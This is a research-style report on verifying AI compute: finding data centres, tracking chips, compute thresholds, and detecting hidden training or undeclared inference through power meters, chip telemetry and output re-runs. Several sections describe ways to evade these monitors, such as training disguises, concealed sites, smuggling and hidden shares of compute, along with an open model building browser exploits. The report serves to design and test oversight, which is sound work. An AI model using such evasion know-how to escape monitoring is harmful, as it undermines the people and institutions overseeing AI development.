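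Large companies have their own reasons to develop the technique. Epoch expects that, as training runs reach their maximum useful length, developers may respond by using more clusters at once. An organisation that wanted to avoid attention could use the same methods to divide 10,000 chips among 20 sites, each drawing about 0.5 MW. It would still have to buy all 10,000 chips, so dividing them would hide the buildings much better than the purchase.

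### When someone else has done the training

Once a developer releases a capable model's weights, anyone with a suitable server can run it without training anything. A government can't detect these users by looking for signs of training.

Open models are already good enough for this to have practical consequences. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 attacked six versions of the Firefox browser. It used security fixes that had not yet reached users to identify the flaws they repaired, then built working attacks for about $1,000 each. At $2 per chip-hour, $1,000 rents an eight-chip server for less than three days.

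Theft has the same effect, except that the thief may get a better model. Copying V4-Pro's weights, stored at 4 bits each, would take less than two hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The most valuable model to steal may be one that outsiders have never used. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 186 on the company's ability index, seven points more than Fable 5.2. At the end of November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, partly to work on the security of its weights.

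Before a model's weights are released or stolen, regulators can use monitoring to identify the few companies whose weights need protection. Afterwards, they can learn from a record of the original training run that the model exists and who made it, but not who is using it.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

Several laws place extra duties on developers whose models exceed a set amount of training compute, often 10^26 FLOP. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI regulation, made the best-known case for such thresholds in 2024. They recommend using training compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then testing what those models can do to determine which precautions their developers must take. Compute suits the first step because developers can calculate it before training begins, and because most small companies can't afford training runs large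 enough to exceed the threshold.

In the same year, the AI researcher Sara Hooker argued against relying on thresholds because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. One of Hooker's examples is Falcon 180B, a model from 2023. Within a year, several much smaller models had overtaken it, including Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has less than a twentieth as many weights. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens of text, compared with Falcon's 3.5 trillion, but still used only about a fifth of Falcon's training compute.

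Heim and Koessler would accept much of this, because they proposed compute as a first filter, not as a complete measure of risk. A first filter can flag many harmless models for further tests, but it fails if it misses the dangerous ones. The Claude figures are the best evidence so far that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP misses some of the most capable models. Since June, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which would cover more models. But Kaplan expects the problem to get worse, and thinks a developer may in future be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP.

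Toby Ord's 2025 objection concerns inference after training. Under the rule of thumb discussed earlier, enough extra inference could make a model below a threshold perform like one far above it. Ord's second argument concerns the loop behind AlphaGo Zero, in which a developer trains each new model on results that the previous one produced with extra inference.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tests both arguments against public data. Ruiloba Portilla wrote it as a fellow of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The paper does not necessarily represent the team's position. The team's proposed treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and oversight for those above 10^22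 FLOP. It would also prohibit using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.

On the first argument, Ruiloba Portilla finds that longer thinking eventually stops helping, and that models with more training compute score higher at every level of inference. Saving one order of magnitude of training compute takes about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, which is almost exactly the rate Ord's rule gives (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.4). They disagree about how far the exchange can go, though Ord had already said that gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude.

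The measurement is also imprecise. On a set of difficult science questions, a model trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to match a model trained with about 10^25 FLOP that used 111,300. That is about 14 times as many tokens, or 1.2 orders of magnitude more, so inference is a slightly better substitute for training compute than the stated figure of 1.4 implies. The training figures for most closed models are estimates, and models with more training compute may also have had better methods.

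The exchange rate varies by task too. Ruiloba Portilla compares two OpenAI models released on the same day, the larger of which had about nine times the training compute of the smaller. The larger model gained about five times as much from extra thinking on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on a test of customer-service tasks. The larger model generally had the advantage on harder tests, which supports using training compute to identify the models that could do the most difficult work.

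Ruiloba Portilla's analysis does not cover repeated attempts in which the owner keeps only the best answer. This is a serious gap for a hidden copy, because repeated attempts at problems with checkable answers might take a small model well beyond the limit Ruiloba Portilla found for a single line of thought.

The reply does not refute Ord's second argument. Ruiloba Portilla finds that developers are making models smaller relative to their training compute, which makes them cheaper to run, and that the cost of reaching a given score on a general index has fallen about 73-fold a year. Other ways of averaging the same data give figures from 27-fold to 32,000-fold. Cheaper inference makes it easier to generate training data by having models think for longer, but we cannot tell from public data whether companies are feeding the results back into new models in the way Ord describes. The reply also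 doesn't address Ord's other claims, such as his claim that stolen weights are worth less when each task needs a lot of inference.

Lower thresholds would deal with some of these problems but make enforcement harder. A run at MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP takes about a month on 1,000 chips and draws 1 MW. At 10^22 FLOP, the level at which oversight would begin, one eight-chip server could finish in 36 days. *backslashN's Shortform* raises a concern about Plan A, a proposal that would make algorithmic progress public on the assumption that governments monitor every cluster large enough to exploit it. If frontier models need less than 10^26 FLOP, a dangerous cluster may be smaller than the plan assumed. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need, which nobody has established.

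OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers set common limits based partly on pre-training loss instead. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137 on Anthropic's index, so a limit on loss could have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Kaplan also warns that developers could make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, and that a limit would push them towards heavier reinforcement learning. He would combine loss with tests of finished models and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures all require access to the model or the company's records, whereas an inspector can count chips without the developer's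 help.

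## What can be seen from outside a data centre?

An inspector has to find chips before counting them. Outsiders can't see the chips inside a building, so they look for what a large number of chips needs, mainly cooling and electricity, and for construction and sales records. This works well for the largest sites but poorly for a site with a thousand chips.

### How researchers find a data centre

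Epoch AI publishes a detailed catalogue of AI data centres. According to its *Methodology*, a search often starts with a news story, a company announcement or a post on social media. For example, the researchers learned about Amazon data centres in Mississippi from the New York Times. They searched satellite images of Madison County until they found a large area of freshly cleared land, then compared the buildings there with an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana.

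From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse or factory. The researchers identify data centres by the cooling units with fans on top, the rows of backup generators beside the building and the electrical substation nearby.

The cooling equipment also gives an estimate of the site's power, because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI estimates how much heat each unit can remove from features such as the number and size of its fans. It then calculates:

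**power of the computing equipment = number of cooling units × capacity of each unit ÷ cooling overhead**

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, from which the model estimates 210.5 MW of cooling. The water flow given in a permit for the building implies about 212 MW. The method is less reliable when an analyst misidentifies the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistakenly applied their cooling-tower model to air-cooled condensers and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. They estimate that 80% of their power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

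Building permits fill some of the gaps. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a US data centre normally needs an air-quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Permit applications may also include blueprints, the address and the owner's name. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of the power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

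An outsider may not be able to tell from the name on a permit who is building a data centre. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* notes that developers often work through obscure holding companies, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC. Cleanview still found more than 500 planned US sites. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026), the research company SemiAnalysis sells a database of 5,000 facilities worldwide, compiled from property records, permits and power use.

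The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares companies' announcements with satellite images of two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, and finds inconsistencies, so such announcements need checking. Ordinary images show construction better than operation, but thermal images can show whether a finished site is running. DataCentreNews UK reports that the satellite company SatVu can record heat day and night at a resolution of 3.5 metres.

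Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because they don't show the number of chips, their type or their power consumption. Epoch AI's cooling estimates partly address the lack of power data. But its researchers usually have to infer the type of chip from what the owner is thought to have bought, so errors in the purchase records carry over into the site estimate.

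Electricity records are another way to find a data centre, because data centres use nearly as much power at night as during the day, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) separates methods that need little or no access to a suspected country from those that need that country's approval. Satellites are in the first group, but power records are hard to get without the electricity company's help.

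People can reveal what images don't show, such as who is using the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists whistleblowers, spies, accidental leaks and official interviews, and describes such methods as highly feasible within a year. These methods are less useful for small sites, which have fewer employees who could talk.

### How much of the world's hardware has an address

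The catalogue covered 13 large US sites when it opened in November 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that these sites held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 15% of all H100-equivalents delivered by then. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), an analysis of how governments could enforce AI treaties, gives the same 15% as a share of a later estimate of the world total, 20.2 million chips.

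Coverage has since tripled. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated it at 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI says the catalogue now lists 96 sites, whose computing equipment has a combined capacity of 15.1 GW. Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the largest power capacity, at 1,037 MW, while SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has the most computing power, at 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

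These sites average 157 MW, so the catalogue provides little evidence of how easy small ones are to find. The researchers mostly look for the largest sites first, and acknowledge that data centres below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing power.

Sales records cover more of the chips but don't show where they are. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says its researchers estimate total sales from chip companies' financial reports, outside analysts and news coverage, then work out who bought the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that this traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to a named company. Another 1.12 million went to Chinese buyers, grouped together in the data, and 3.36 million went to other owners, including smaller cloud companies and some unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted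 for.

Epoch AI counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company, so most of the hardware that OpenAI and Anthropic use is listed under other companies' names.

Smuggling can remove many chips from the official records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Trade statistics contain signs of this smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At 1 kW each, 660,000 H100-equivalents would draw 660 MW, enough to fill 66 sites of 10 MW.

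### How small a site can be before it blends in

Koopmanschap and Barten looked at what happens to each outward sign of a data centre as the site gets smaller.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Buildings that look similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few of the same size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
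| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | Many shops and offices |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in about 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch, but needs cooling equipment normally found at much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a small building is therefore unusual enough to justify a closer look.

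Cooling towers make economic sense only above roughly 5 to 10 MW. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents is more likely to use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes also found on the roofs of hospitals and supermarkets. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre shipping container, and its cooling units look like those on 43% of US commercial buildings.

Power use also becomes less distinctive as sites get smaller. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, few enough for investigators to check one by one. But a steady 10 MW load could also be a paper mill, a large hospital or one of the 137 cryptocurrency mines that US officials have identified. At 100 kW, the possible matches include millions of ordinary businesses. Some AI training uses nearly as little power. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites a figure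 of 3,600 kWh a day for training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, which is an average of 150 kW. Ansari adds that no published study has measured how often power monitoring would mistake other work for AI training.

The best evidence for a limit near 10 MW comes from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

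Four sites are too few to locate the limit precisely. A program that recognised half of all small data centres would miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their figure rests on a single open study. That study shows that detection is possible at 10 MW, but doesn't show that it is impossible below that. Intelligence agencies may also have better methods.

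Searching a whole country is also harder than recognising known sites, because even a low rate of false alarms creates a lot of work. If a program checked a million buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, investigators would have 10,000 false leads, many times the number of data centres above 10 MW in the world. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore recommend using satellite images as a first filter and confirming the results with other evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) similarly says that images and public reports are likely to be especially useful when combined with inspections of suspicious sites.

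Researchers who use only public sources may do worse than the 10 MW figure implies. The Federation of American Scientists report focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW because smaller ones may be in existing buildings without clear visual features. Some large sites are also hard to identify. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's standard data centre can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as newer chips produce more heat in the same space.

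These estimates all assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Concealment lets larger sites go undetected, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think the upper end would be difficult to conceal, but say the question needs more research. If McCandlish's figure is right, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could repeat the training run of most 2026 Claude models in under a month. Only sales records set a firm upper limit, because a hidden site can't contain more chips than those records leave unaccounted for.

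### Following chips from the factory

Governments could avoid much of this search by recording each chip when a factory makes it. This is feasible because few companies make the hardware. Besides TSMC and ASML, Koopmanschap and Barten point to SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, the only companies that make high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory next to the processor). TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging that joins the memory to the processor.

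In one proposed system, officials record every new AI chip at the factory and follow it through testing, packaging and installation in a facility that inspectors monitor. Nobody may move a chip outside the system without permission, and factories that officials can't monitor have to stop production. If this works, governments need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement begins, because no new chips can reach such sites afterwards.

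This approach tracks individual chips, so it depends much less on the size of a site. A chip has the same serial number whether its owner installs it with seven others or with 100,000. Size still matters a little, because stealing a few chips is easier than stealing thousands. Secret chip factories could also become practical if the amount of computing power that worries governments falls far enough. Koopmanschap and Barten expect even these factories to be easier to find than the small data centres they would supply.

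The main weakness is the chips already sold. A tracking system that starts now would have to find about 20 million H100-equivalents that left the factory untracked. If owners declared 99.9% of them, the remaining 20,000 would be enough for 2,500 eight-chip servers. The analysis also leaves out gaming cards and ordinary processors, which are far more numerous and can run smaller models.

Ansari warns that chip production is becoming less concentrated and that some proposed controls would arrive late. For example, meters built into chips to count their operations would take an estimated 18 months to 4 years to develop, then another 4 years to reach enough chips. Koopmanschap and Barten are less worried because they think the supply chain is unlikely to spread out in the next few years. They and Ansari could both be right, because officials can start recording serial numbers without redesigning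 any chips. Basic tracking could therefore begin while there are still few factories, even if built-in meters come too late.

### Treaty limits compared with detection limits

Several proposed treaties would limit both the computing power anyone can gather in one place and the size of training runs. The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes one set of limits in *Keep the Future Human*, and Andrea Miotti and colleagues propose another in *A Narrow Path*. The strictest limit on hardware is in the MIRI treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China adopt it. The table shows the limits collected by Koopmanschap and Barten, converted to H100-equivalents at 10^15 FLOP/s each.

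| Proposal | Licence or monitoring required above | Prohibited above |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | 1,000 (1 MW) | 100,000 (100 MW) |
| Miotti and colleagues | 100 (100 kW) | 10,000 (10 MW) |
| Scher and colleagues | 16 (16 kW) | No separate hardware limit |

Satellites could help enforce both prohibitions. Aguirre's starts at ten times the detection limit, which is the size of the smallest sites that Clymer's program found reliably. Miotti and colleagues' starts almost exactly at that limit. But the thresholds for licences and monitoring are all too low for satellites to help. The lowest is 16 H100s, which fit in two eight-chip servers and are about 1/600 of the detection limit.

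The low hardware limit makes more sense alongside the treaty's limits on training. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach the treaty's oversight level of 10^22 FLOP and almost five years to reach its ban at 10^24. An owner with fewer chips would therefore find a banned run very hard to carry out. But a single eight-chip H200 server can run a copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and it falls below both the hardware and satellite limits.

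Scher and colleagues make verification central to their proposed agreement because the parties would not trust each other. A limit of 16 chips would have to rely on owners declaring their hardware, officials tracking new chips and people reporting violations. Inspectors could then check the declared chips inside the building. Small groups of undeclared older chips would be the hardest to find, and satellite images would barely help.

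### The state of US rules on chip location

No US law yet requires AI chips to report their location, but Congress is close to passing one. The Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require some form of location check on advanced chips abroad. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add the Act and two related bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, agreed on 3 December. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill then, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

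The bill allows several kinds of check, which Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists as inspections, company statements and "pings", in which a chip answers a signal. A server at a known location can time the answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the answer returns within one millisecond, the chip can be at most 100 km away. Several servers can narrow down the area, but network delays limit the accuracy. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate of about 20 miles at best, which is usually enough to identify the country but not the building.

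The US chip industry's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines the options and recommends a central ping system, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It says the cost is feasible and the system should produce useful leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that policymakers have paid too little attention to the system's shortcomings.

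The bill's details could weaken it further. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose among the methods. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects that the text mentions "periodic" inspections but doesn't require random or short-notice ones. The bill also applies only to chips abroad, while most of the sites in Epoch AI's catalogue are in the United States.

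Nvidia announced on 30 November that smaller cloud companies outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software, though no law yet requires Nvidia to do this (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software checks GPU locations using data from the servers and the delay in their signals. It covers more than 100,000 chips (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*), while the world has about 20 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will take effect (Voltgrid News).

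## What can measurements inside a data centre show?

Checking a chip's location doesn't show what the chip is doing. Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitoring with meters installed in known facilities to keep working at much smaller sizes than the search for hidden sites, because inspectors monitor each chip individually. Lower limits would make this monitoring more expensive because they would cover more owners.

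Most of the research asks whether the chips are training a model, because proposed treaties would restrict training. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, countries could keep using their chips as long as inspectors could confirm that nobody was using them for forbidden work, such as large-scale training. Otherwise, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Owners would be allowed to run any number of copies of an existing model.

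### Why training and inference look different

In each cycle of training, the chips run a batch of text through the model (the forward pass), work backwards to calculate how each weight should change (the backward pass), and then update the weights. In a large run, thousands of chips do this in step and have to combine their results before the next cycle. They draw more power while calculating than while exchanging data. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, model a cycle of about one second, with power falling by about 30% during the exchange. If one run used the whole of a 10 MW site, the site's draw would fall by about 3 MW and recover about once a second.

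Inference has no such shared rhythm. Requests arrive at different times and need answers of different lengths, and the servers add copies to each batch and remove them while it runs. Each server still makes many passes through the model every second, but these passes aren't synchronised across servers, so the site's total power fluctuates irregularly.

Training also takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, because the backward pass needs twice as much as the forward pass. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) consider this the hardest sign to remove, because training requires the backward pass.

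### Three ways to recognise training

The simplest equipment is a power meter on the whole facility. Kimpson and colleagues wrote a program that looks for the training cycle in the meter's readings. The cycle's frequency drifts, for example when one overheating chip delays all the others, so the program tracks it with a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave research. In simulations, it caught at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of the five-minute periods without a large run. A simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98% of steady runs but only 59% of those with slight drift. The meter only needs to take two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

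At a false alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window, an honest operator would set off about three false alarms a day, because a day has 288 windows. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the evidence from a whole day, with a target of one false alarm per thousand days of honest operation. They tested eight ways of hiding at various strengths, and in 43 of 46 tests the program caught at least 95% of runs from a single window. The most effective disguise hid 73% of the windows, but the daily test caught 87% of runs that used it. That disguise made learning less efficient, so the developer needed 93% more compute to reach the same result. The 93% figure comes from an experiment with a model of only 30 million parameters and may be different for a large one.

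The main weakness is that all the power readings were simulated. The training part of the simulation uses published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part themselves and have not compared it with a real service. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) provides public recordings of real H100s during training, fine-tuning and inference, with a reading every 0.1 seconds. That is frequent enough for the program, but the recordings come from individual servers, and the paper uses a model to scale them up to a facility. A test on a real site would be much stronger evidence.

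Rahman and Tajdari used readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. They collected nine readings a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop card to the B200. The runs included training, inference and unrelated work such as video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier could distinguish training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, using 30 seconds of readings. It also worked on chip models that were not in its training data, provided the data included a variety of other models.

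The detector wrongly flagged about 3% of the time windows with no training. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips doing only inference would have about 300 chips wrongly flagged at any moment. Inspectors could ignore most of these errors if they moved from chip to chip, because a large training run occupies many chips for weeks.

Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to recognise them. The classifier averaged 95% accuracy on ordinary disguises it had not seen. It did worst against an attacker who had studied an earlier version of it, catching 43% to 87% of the training. When a job used several chips, it caught at least 99.6% of disguised runs. This is encouraging for detecting large-scale training, which always uses many chips.

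These results depend on readings that an operator who controls the chips' software could falsify, so the method needs tamper-resistant counters and a secure way to send the readings to the inspectors.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided relying on the chip's own reports by clamping a current probe around the power cable of a single H200 and taking 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy when tested on models that were not in its training data. Training was recognisable mainly because the chip draws less power while it updates the weights, when it mostly waits for memory.

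Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training under four disguises, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. They tested the classifier on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises and 48% to 88% under the fourth. An extra rule raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98%, but they designed the rule for that disguise, so this result gives little indication of how well the method would work on a new one.

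| | Kimpson and colleagues | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the readings come from | Meter on the whole facility | The chips' own counters | Probe on one chip's power cable |
| Evidence | Simulated power readings | 1,404 runs on nine models of chip | 930 recordings from one H200 |
| Time needed | 5 minutes | 30 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Result without hiding | At least 96% of training runs caught | 98.2% accuracy | 97% accuracy |
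| Hardest disguise | 27% of windows caught, 87% of runs in a day | 43% caught | 48–88% caught, or at least 98% with an extra rule |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because the studies used different kinds of data and set their alarms differently. They also need very different amounts of equipment, since one meter covers a whole facility, while watching every chip at a 10,000-chip site would need 10,000 probes.

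Reinforcement learning, which is largely running the model, may be harder to recognise than these results imply. Neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp list it among their main training jobs.

All three methods classify running models only as "not training". A thousand copies of a model working on a weapon design would fall into the same category as a thousand customers asking for recipes. Kimpson and colleagues go furthest, since they treat declared inference as the innocent case against which they set their alarm.

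A fleet might occasionally set off that alarm by accident. Kimpson and colleagues warn that servers working through a large batch of questions can repeat the same operations in step, much as they do in training. In a related test, three other classifiers that used more features of the power readings each flagged regular pulses of inference requests as training at least 97% of the time. An inspector who followed up such an alarm might discover a fleet, but would need evidence beyond the power readings.

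### How much computing a power reading can rule out

Even if a meter can't identify the job, it might help put limits on estimates of how much computing took place, because every operation uses energy. But the energy per operation varies. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured between 0.8 and 19.5 trillionths of a joule per operation on an Nvidia A100, depending mainly on the precision of the numbers. The amount of computing done with the same amount of energy could therefore vary by a factor of about 25.

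They calculated what share of the chip's full-speed capacity could go to undeclared work without making the total energy use look suspicious.

| What the inspectors know or assume | Largest share that could stay hidden |
|---|---|
| Total energy, and the number precision of the declared work | 116% |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 34% |
| Also that the hidden work resembles a measured language-model task | 7.1% |
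| Also that the chip was never cold and idle | 5.9% |

The first figure can exceed 100% because it measures capacity at the declared precision, and the chip works faster at lower precisions. These figures are upper limits that real operators may not be able to reach, but in an actual test Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity. The lower figures also hold only if inspectors know the chip's clock speed, and no method for checking that is ready for use.

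These results are for one chip, and Kimpson and colleagues do not extend them to a whole facility. If the best figure of 5.9% held for a site with 10,000 H100s, the hidden work could equal that of 590 chips running at full speed. A copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro writing 60 tokens per second uses 0.6% of one chip's arithmetic capacity, so 590 chips could supply the arithmetic for almost 100,000 copies. One copy needs an eight-chip server, which would use less than 0.1% of the site's power, well below the 5% error in power readings that the study allows for.

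Power accounting could reveal a very large undeclared fleet, but not one hidden copy on a big site. It also works only if the declared work took place. A power meter can't confirm that, so inspectors would need a way to check the work itself.

### Checking what the model wrote

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes how inspectors at known facilities could confirm first that the declared models produced the declared outputs, and then that the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. The paper identifies six independent sources of evidence. Three are technical (security features in the chips, taps on the network cables, and sensors such as power meters), and the others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. The paper covers only computing that uses thousands of chips for several months. It warns that operators could probably get around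 the technical methods until researchers solve the open problems it lists.

The most developed check is to re-run a sample of the outputs. An exact repeat is difficult because rounding differs slightly depending on the hardware and on which other requests share the batch. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model answered the same question 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though it always chose the most likely token.

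In their solution, the operator and the inspector use the same random numbers to choose tokens. Over 98% of the tokens then match, and where they differ there are usually only two or three plausible alternatives. The inspector scores how far each token is from the expected one and averages the scores. With 300 tokens, the average almost perfectly distinguished a model from a version compressed to 4 bits per weight. The inspector already has the whole text and can process it all at once, which is 3 to 5 times faster than generating it. Re-running 1% of a site's output would therefore take roughly 0.2% to 0.3% of the compute used to produce all of the output.

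Re-running a model requires its weights, which companies guard closely. Cryptographic proofs could avoid the need to share them, but Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that took about 44 minutes per token for a small model. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims for a proof that anyone could check on an ordinary processor without learning the model's weights, its size or whether it is a mixture of experts. The proof would cover any hidden reasoning as well as the visible answer.

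Customers can do a weaker check themselves. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes how to identify a model from its answers to ordinary questions, using at most a few hundred tokens per test. The method needs a trusted copy of the same model for comparison, so it suits a public service better than an internal model that no outsider has used.

A different approach is to record everything that enters or leaves the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a device that calculates a fingerprint of all this data. The operator keeps the data, and the inspector receives only the fingerprints, which would no longer match if anyone changed the data afterwards. Later, the inspector picks some fingerprints at random, and the operator must produce the matching data so that a secure facility can re-run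 the work.

If a share p of the records is false and the inspector checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

**chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

With 3,200 checks, an inspector has a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreports 0.1% of the records, however large the site is. If only one record in a million is false, the same chance takes 3.2 million checks. The method therefore works well for finding a large undeclared fleet, but poorly for finding a single copy that sends out a few answers.

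The device is still only a design, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. It is meant to make the results of undeclared work hard to send out through the cables. It would not stop that work from taking place inside the building, and it relies on inspectors to watch the site for other ways of carrying the results out.

Counting outgoing data works much better for model weights than for answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) used the re-running method to limit how much stolen data someone could hide in a model's ordinary replies. On a 30-billion-parameter model, the method left less than 0.5% of the replies' information capacity available for hiding data. At that rate, stealing a 1 TB model from a service that sends out about 1 TB a day would take more than 200 days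 instead of one.

That would probably make the theft pointless, or give the company time to notice it. But 1 TB in 200 days is still about 58 kilobytes a second, and a ten-page answer is only about 30 kilobytes, so the limit would hardly affect someone who wanted the solution to one hard problem.

### Could measurements separate the three advantages?

None of these studies tried to distinguish a fast copy of a model from a large fleet of copies, or a clever model from an ordinary one. We have to infer whether this is possible from how the hardware works.

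A reliable count of tokens would give the number of copies multiplied by their average speed, but neither figure separately. A power reading adds a loose upper limit on the same product, if the inspectors know roughly how much arithmetic the model needs per token. To separate speed from the number of copies, they need a measurement that depends on the speed of each copy.

Batch size is one possible sign of fast copies, because they run in smaller batches, which give the chips less arithmetic to do. Rahman and Tajdari's readings include power and memory activity, and a classifier might be able to recognise the difference from these. However, a normal chatbot service also runs small batches when few people are using it. Finer distinctions may also need better data. Rahman and Tajdari mention an earlier system, WAVE, that distinguished kinds of inference with 87% to 93% accuracy, but its measurements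 increased running time by 1,200% to 5,300%.

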